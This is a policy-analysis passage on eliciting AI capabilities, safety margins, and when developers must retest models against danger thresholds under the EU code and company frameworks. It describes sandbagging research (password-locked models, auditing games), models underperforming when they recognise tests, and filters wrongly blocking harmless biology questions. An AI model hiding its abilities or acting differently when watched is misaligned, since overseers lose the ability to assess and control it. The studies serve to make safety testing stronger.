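Some of the evidence does point to the tools. SecureBio found that the agent did about as well as o3 on tasks where finding and combining sources didn't help much, and better than o3 where it did. On ten very difficult questions that required searching the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But ten questions is a tiny sample, and SecureBio chose ones that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model in the comparison. On OpenAI's virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. *ChatGPT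 Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside review, judged the agent's results on dangerous-capability tests to be similar to o3's overall.

SecureBio also encountered under-elicitation in its tests. At one point the agent stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores on the test questions fell below o3's. Staff noticed because they were using the product by hand. Someone who saw only the scores might have underestimated the model's capabilities.

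Tools can also make a model look more capable than it is. A model with a browser may find the answers to a test online instead of working them out. In April, OpenAI reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, just above the median expert's 42%. It later reported a lower score after doing more to exclude answers the model could look up. Testers who add tools therefore have to guard against overestimating a model's capabilities as well as underestimating them.

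OpenAI applied the High label to the launch of the agent rather than to a set of weights. This makes sense for deciding which safeguards a product needs. But if tools and software accounted for much of the extra risk, a customer could have gotten some of the same help by connecting o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, to a browser and similar programs.

### Experiments that hide an ability

Evaluators can check whether results are still rising at the largest token budget they try. If they are, the final score is only a lower bound. AISI is working on a related idea, the minimum budget at which a model stops solving new tasks. Evaluators can learn from these checks that they need more tokens, but not that they are using the wrong prompt or missing a useful method.

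To study that problem, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. A simple way to express success is:

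share recovered = (elicited score − locked score) / (password score − locked score)

Suppose a model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it. If a tester who doesn't have the password raises the score to 50%, they have recovered three-quarters of the 40-point gap.

Fine-tuning worked well. For tasks that required long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, though multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Poor examples worked less well, however many the testers used. When testers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning still often succeeded. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would demonstrate the task. This is a particular problem for thresholds about novel weapons, where testers may have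 neither a good example nor a safe way to judge the model's answer.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the exercise more adversarial in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models. Some were trained to sandbag, or hide their true ability, and others were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. After up to 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it classified one of the five correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

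Yet training on just one correct answer to a question from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This did not reliably show which models were sandbagging, because it sometimes improved the harmless ones too. That matters less for a threshold determination, since the developer needs to know what a model can do and doesn't have to prove that it was hiding anything. But training on other tests, where the models had not been hiding anything, failed to recover the missing ability.

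Models may also underperform when they recognise that they are being tested. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being deliberately trained to. The password experiments also don't measure how much a new tool or scaffold could add. Recovering 100% of a planted ability shows that a method works on that kind of hiding, but not how much ability remains undiscovered in another model.

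Elicitation methods are still changing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) describes recovering hidden abilities by altering selected internal components of a model, though it calls fine-tuning on correct examples the most widely adopted approach. The tests a model passed in 2025 therefore did not include every method that testers could now use.

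### The elicitation standard in the EU code

The EU's code of practice (Samwald and colleagues, Appendix 3.2) requires the full assessment before release to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise the risk of under-elicitation, for example by adapting inference compute, scaffolding, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. The provider must at least match the elicitation ability of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario it is assessing. It must also match the way it expects people to use the model, including the software the provider plans to build around the model and any tools it knows customers already use with similar models.

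The first requirement makes the testers' effort depend on the danger they are testing for. For a novice asking for help with a virus, a tester might need good prompts and a browser. For a well-funded group attacking a power grid, the tester should try large token budgets, specialised scaffolds and perhaps fine-tuning. The second requirement would rule out testing a model's hacking ability with software that discards its reasoning if the provider sells a product that keeps that reasoning.

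The code also calls for enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineers to find the software bugs and refusals that can make a score too low. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compares this standard with what eight developers had published about their tests. The practices it lists include setting flexible token limits in hacking tests and scoring biology tests by whether any of five attempts succeeds.

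It is less clear whether the standard covers methods that don't exist yet. Read literally, it does not, since a provider can't match a skill that nobody has. But the code's recitals refer to reasonably foreseeable software and inference compute, and to extrapolating trends when identifying risks. A provider should therefore allow for customers running its model for longer as prices fall, and for new software that combines familiar ideas.

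On this reading, the earlier example of 50 copies working together seems foreseeable. METR's Triframe already runs several copies of a model in parallel, so a provider releasing a model in January 2027 could hardly claim that nobody had thought of coordinating them. The provider might not have foreseen how well the copies would work together, but it could have tried a simple version of the setup. By contrast, a provider can only deal with a truly new method once it appears, by reassessing the model and updating its Model Report.

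### Crossed at release or at discovery?

Suppose a provider tests a model, finds it below a capability threshold, and releases it on 1 February 2027. On 1 September, an outsider publishes a method that brings the same weights above the threshold. It is then unclear when the model crossed the threshold.

One answer is that the model was above the threshold all along, because its weights never changed. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model exhibits an ability if it performs well on a representative set of inputs, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies much of the ability. On this view, the model possessed the ability in February and the provider failed to find it.

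The other answer is that it crossed in September. If nobody could use the ability before then, it could not have harmed anyone, and the provider could not have tested for it. The best answer probably depends on what the outsider did:

| What the outsider did | Could someone have used the ability in February? | More sensible date of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Turned on a well-known setting that the provider had not tried | Yes | Release |
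| Spent 20 times as many tokens on each task | Yes, with enough money | Release |
| Invented a new way to prompt or organise the model | Probably not | Discovery |
| Connected a new tool that supplies a missing skill | No | When the tool became available |

The last case also raises the question of whether the rule applies to the model alone or to the model with its tools. If a program carries out an attack by itself, the attack is not the model's capability just because the model can start the program. This distinction hardly matters for deciding on safeguards, because the combination is equally dangerous either way.

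Under EU law, the date a model crosses a threshold could have large consequences, because duties begin when the model meets the condition for the systemic-risk class. That date is rarely in doubt at present, since under the guidelines only compute triggers notification. It would often be in doubt if the Commission added a capability benchmark through a delegated act.

If the example model had met such a benchmark at release, its notice would have been due by 15 February, more than six months before anyone published the method. Strictly, the deadline could be even earlier, because the provider finished the weights before releasing them. The provider would also have had to meet the extra assessment, security and incident-reporting duties throughout that period. If the model met the benchmark only on 1 September, the notice would be due by 15 September.

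Article 52 makes no special provision for a model that has met the requirement without anyone noticing. A literal reading therefore favours the earlier date and creates a duty that an honest provider could not have fulfilled.

The rules on fines soften this, because *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine providers that infringe the Act intentionally or negligently. A provider that used the best methods available in February could be late without being at fault, but one that tested its model with a tiny token budget, or left out a tool that its own customers had, would find it harder to deny negligence. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, so a careful record of how it elicited the model's abilities could be very valuable. *Frontier Lag* argues that a capability claim without its elicitation method describes only a test configuration.

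The puzzle can already arise when a model crosses the compute threshold but its provider persuades the Commission that it does not belong in the class. If new scaffolding later makes the model as capable as the leading ones, the provider must notify the Commission again. That alone does not mean the first notice was faulty, but if the benchmark scores in it came from a poor setup, the provider may have carelessly given the Commission incorrect information.

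Better elicitation does not always move a model closer to the EU's class, however, because the Act compares it with the most advanced models. If a new method helps every model equally, the model may stay as far behind as before. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute, which suggests that some older models will fall further behind. To find out, a regulator would have to retest the leading models with the new method. A fixed threshold, such as OpenAI's High level in biology, does not depend on how other models perform, so even an old model can cross it with a new method.

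If the European Commission designates a model, the provider's duties start when the provider learns of the decision, so they aren't backdated. The criteria for designation include evaluations of a model's capabilities and the tools it can access, so the Commission could act on a discovery like the one in September. Not backdating the duties is fair to a provider that tested carefully, but it also benefits one that barely tested.

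A rule based only on discovery has a similar weakness, because a provider could postpone its duties by not looking. A better rule would start the duties when the provider knows about the ability or should have found it with the methods then available. A criminal might also have found the method before the provider did, in May, and used it quietly all summer. Once the provider learns of it in September, it should search whatever logs it has kept from 1 February onwards, even if its legal duties began only that week.

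## Whether a safety margin can replace repeated determinations

A safety margin is a gap between a measured result and a threshold that allows for error and for gains from tools and methods that don't exist yet. If a provider knew the most its model could ever gain after release, it could test the model once and, if the result was far enough below the threshold, never test it again. Without a known limit on those gains, the result holds only for a while, and the provider has to repeat the test.

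### How long a finding lasts

A finding that a model is below a threshold lasts until the next test if:

measured score + measurement error + (monthly gain × months) < threshold

The error is the largest amount by which the test could plausibly have understated the model's ability. The monthly gain includes improvement from new tools, better prompts, longer runs and any further training.

In a hypothetical case, the threshold is 80 points on a hacking test and a model scores 62, with an error of 6. That leaves 80 − 62 − 6 = 12 points for later gains.

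| Monthly gain | Time until the margin runs out |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 12 months |
| 2 points | 6 months |
| 3 points | 4 months |
| 6 points | 2 months |

The provider has to finish the next test and build any stronger safeguards before the margin runs out. A 12-point margin that shrinks by 3 points a month lasts four months. If the evaluation takes one month and the safeguards take another, the provider has to start the next test within two months of the last one.

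A company that tests on a fixed schedule can use the same condition to set a passing score. If tests are six months apart and scores rise 3 points a month, a model has to score below 56 (80 − 6 − 18) to pass. The model in the example scored 62, so the company would have to retest it sooner or add safeguards now.

A single determination can be enough only if the provider replaces the monthly gain with the most the model could ever gain. If that were 10 points, the total would be 62 + 6 + 10 = 78, and one test would be enough. Such a limit is most believable for a hosted model with a short life, because the provider controls the updates and many of the tools, and can withdraw the model when the margin runs out. The provider cannot withdraw weights once they are published. The gains from any one technique may level off, but the provider would also have to know that no later technique will add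 to them.

### Why a sudden jump defeats the calculation

The condition assumes steady gains. Suppose the example model is gaining 2 points a month, so its margin should last six months. After two months, a customer connects it to a new tool that adds 15 points. The total is now 62 + 6 + 4 + 15 = 87, and the model may have crossed the threshold four months before the margin was due to run out.

The provider could have left room for a 15-point jump as well. It would then have needed a score below 47 (80 − 6 − 12 − 15) to wait six months between tests. But it would have treated models as dangerous when they scored 33 points below the threshold. If jumps of that size are rare, most of these would be false alarms.

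Some measured jumps are much bigger, such as Claude Opus 5's rise from about 30% to almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with Strands Agents' software. A margin of 70 points would clear only models that scored below 10 on the example test, even before any allowance for error. But a margin is the wrong remedy for most of that gap, because testers could have found much of it by giving the model a better setup. A margin makes more sense for the uncertainty that remains after testers have made a serious effort.

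A developer may also be slow to notice that the pace has changed. Zinner compares successive versions of Anthropic's stock-market filing. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration in its own development only afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. The filing concerns Anthropic's overall progress, but a company that is late to notice an acceleration there could easily be late to notice gains by one released model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists sudden changes in capability with scale as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models.

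### The margin in the EU code

The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin but doesn't set its size. Under Measure 4.1, Samwald and colleagues require providers to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

- the sources of risk, such as capability improvements after the assessment
- the assessment itself, such as under-elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments
- the safeguards, which people may get around or switch off

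Capability improvements correspond to the monthly gain in the condition above, and under-elicitation corresponds to the measurement error. The allowance for safeguards has no equivalent in the condition, which concerns what a model can do without them. A provider that relies on a filter to keep the risk acceptable therefore needs some extra margin in case the filter fails.

The accuracy of past assessments is probably the best starting point for choosing a margin. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider's last five models gained 4, 6, 7, 9 and 18 points in the six months after their assessments. A margin of 12 points would have covered four of the five models, but covering all five would have taken 18. A provider might accept the smaller margin for a moderate harm and insist on the larger one for help with a deadly virus, which fits the code's requirement that the margin be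 appropriate for the risk. But five models are a small sample, and a new kind of tool could produce a bigger gain than any of them.

The provider's Model Report must give details of the margin, how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ from the current one. The AI Office can then compare the margin with these plans. If a provider has left 5 points for later gains but plans a large round of reinforcement learning, the Office has good reason to question the margin.

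Measure 4.2 also requires a provider to act when it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. If the example model gains 3 points a month, it could reach 77 points after three months, including the error. A provider in that position shouldn't wait for a test result above 80.

Under the code, a margin can't replace later tests. Even with a wide margin, a provider must run its lighter tests at the trigger points it has chosen, and must usually update the Model Report every six months. This seems the right way to combine margins and tests, because the margin covers the time between tests and each new test shows whether the last margin was big enough.

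### How companies decide when to retest

Early company policies used fixed triggers. Most of these were based on effective compute rather than raw training compute.

| Company | Earlier trigger for a new test | Approach in the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than a doubling of effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Tests for each deployment the policy covers and during development, with occasional deeper tests |
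| Anthropic | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months of other improvements (2023), later six months (2024) | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models |
| Google DeepMind | A sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Checks throughout a model's life, with a lower capability level that triggers an earlier assessment |

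Anthropic's first trigger for repeating its tests was a fourfold increase in effective compute. For a safety margin, it wanted the tests to show that a model would need at least six times its effective compute to reach a threshold. That left a factor of 1.5 for error and for gains from other sources. Davidson and colleagues estimated that many improvements after pre-training are worth at least a fivefold increase in compute, far more than the 1.5 allowed for. Anthropic therefore also needed a trigger based on time.

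The sixfold margin was hard to apply. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, so it had used rough predictions instead. Some of its tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic considered the resulting risk minimal.

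Anthropic dropped the fixed margin that month and instead required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in the change log that specific methods can become outdated, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set the margin's exact size. Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. One round had finished three days late, and Anthropic thought the delay had improved the results.

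This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how fast models improve. At 2 points a month, waiting another three months uses up 6 points of margin, which is as much as the entire measurement error in the example, so better testing could not make up for the wait by reducing that error. But if rushed testing had missed 15 points of ability, the longer interval would be well worth it. A company can avoid some of this trade-off by running quick tests often and thorough ones less often.

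OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* takes roughly that approach. In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often and with less additional training than before. It therefore wants tests it can repeat quickly, plus periodic deeper tests to check that the quick ones are still valid. The same advances weaken the case for a trigger based on compute, since a model can improve a lot before its training compute doubles. When a model may be hiding its ability, one of OpenAI's options is to use a conservative upper estimate of what the model could do, which is another kind of safety margin.

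Anthropic's latest policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and has no trigger based on compute. Each Risk Report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. By the time the next report comes out, that information could be about seven months old. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks the best models can complete would grow about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. This growth is between successive models and doesn't measure how much a released model improves, but a company's newest internal model could still be far ahead of anything in its last report.

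Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Neither rule clearly covers an existing model that becomes more capable because a customer has found a new tool. If the jump in the earlier example happened two months after a Risk Report, Anthropic might not have to report on it for another four months, though it could respond sooner.

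Google DeepMind has turned part of its safety margin into a separate, lower threshold. Its first framework was already designed to warn the company if a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind (2025) stated that it also applies safeguards before models reach those levels. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches one of these levels gets a proportionate assessment and safeguards while it is still below the critical level. Outsiders can check a published level more easily than an unstated margin, but the company still has to decide how far below the critical level to set it.

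Fixed triggers made it easy to see whether a company had tested on time. The newer policies depend more on judgement, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether a change is a sensible adaptation or a retreat. In their December 2025 assessment of 12 company policies, Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and they pointed to the need for change logs. They recommend safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median score was 21% in the category that includes monitoring models against thresholds. A company that matched the best of its peers on every point in that category would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by adopting practices that other companies already use.

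The assessment came out before February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That is fair, but a company that misses a fixed testing date visibly breaks a promise, whereas a poor judgement about timing may not.

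Companies can also slow down when their safeguards fall behind. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. A pause gives the company more time before the public gets a stronger model, but it doesn't stop customers from getting more capability out of the models they already have.

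### Adding safeguards without a firm finding

A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as though it has. Anthropic did this on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. It had prepared these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

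Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this. But it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had been able to for every earlier model, and it needed more detailed study to reach a firm conclusion. In the planning trial described earlier, people using the model did much better than those with only the internet. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 the same day without ASL-3 safeguards because it could still rule out the danger for that model.

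The decision followed from a change in the burden of proof. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so a model with an uncertain result could fail this requirement even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent two months after the decision, and about Astra in August 2026.

The case for this approach depends on the costs of the two possible errors. If p is the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, extra safeguards are worthwhile when:

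p × cost of a missed crossing > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed crossing would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer should then add the safeguards if p is above about 2% (1/51). If a false alarm meant cancelling the model, a missed crossing might be only five times as bad, and p would have to be above about 17% (1/6) to justify cancelling. The developer can therefore justify a much wider safety margin when the consequence is added safeguards than when it is cancellation.

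Acting early also lets a developer gain experience with the safeguards before they become essential, and release the model while the slow studies continue. The approach worked well when OpenAI warned about Astra in August, since further tests confirmed the crossing within four weeks. Hong and colleagues' laboratory results suggest that Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 may have been a false alarm, but their trial was too small to settle the question.

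### Vague thresholds

Critics can object that "cannot rule out" is a much vaguer standard than "has crossed". Two companies with equally capable models could reach opposite conclusions because one has more cautious staff. A company that wants to avoid extra duties could simply declare itself confident. Stelling and colleagues' findings support this concern. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on subjective words such as "severe" and "acceptable".

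Anthropic has had the same problem with its thresholds for automated AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Using an earlier model as the benchmark is a sensible way around the problem, because testers can compare two models more easily than they can judge whether one could replace a researcher. It works best when the resulting duty is light, such as writing a report.

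By the summer, the estimated acceleration was so close to Anthropic's threshold that any reasonable margin would have included it. The threshold now requires AI to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's public report gave the acceleration as less than a factor of 2, but METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was about 1.97, according to Zinner. The policy gives the example of a normal year in which effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would mean 81-fold growth, and 1.97 times the pace would mean about 76-fold. Nobody can measure progress accurately enough to be sure which of the two has happened. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July, but with even a 5% margin, Anthropic would have had to treat it as crossed.

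A company can make a precautionary rule less vague by publishing the margin in advance. In the first example, the provider could commit to adding safeguards to any model that scores 60 or more on the hacking test, without claiming that the model has reached 80. Outsiders could then check the decision against the score, though they could still dispute the choice of 60 or whether the testers had tried hard enough.

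Uncertain findings are also a weak basis for persuading others to act. When Anthropic (2026) announced the February rewrite, it said it had hoped clear thresholds would help the industry and governments agree on when stronger measures were necessary. A company can add its own filters because it isn't sure about a model, but it will have more trouble convincing a competitor to delay a launch for the same reason.

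### Effects on harmless uses

A false alarm can stop people from using a model for legitimate work. Suppose users ask a hosted model a million harmless biology questions a day, and a new filter wrongly blocks one in 500. The filter would block 2,000 harmless questions a day, many of them probably from students, doctors and researchers. If the model was never above the threshold, the filter denies these people answers without making anyone safer.

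More precise safeguards can reduce the problem. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include filter exemptions for trusted users and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. The EU code encourages methods that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing a model's value for medicine, and says that these methods take more effort than less precise ones. Exemptions help an established laboratory more than an independent researcher or a student, who may have trouble proving that their work is legitimate.

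Precautions can also become permanent by default. A developer that can't rule out a crossing for one model will usually find it even harder to do so for the next, more capable one. It also has little commercial reason to pay for a long study that might show the first model was harmless, because most customers will have moved on by the time the results arrive. The safeguards may still be right for the newer models, but a small, older model could keep restrictions it never needed unless the developer sets a date to review them or lets outside researchers test whether they are necessary.
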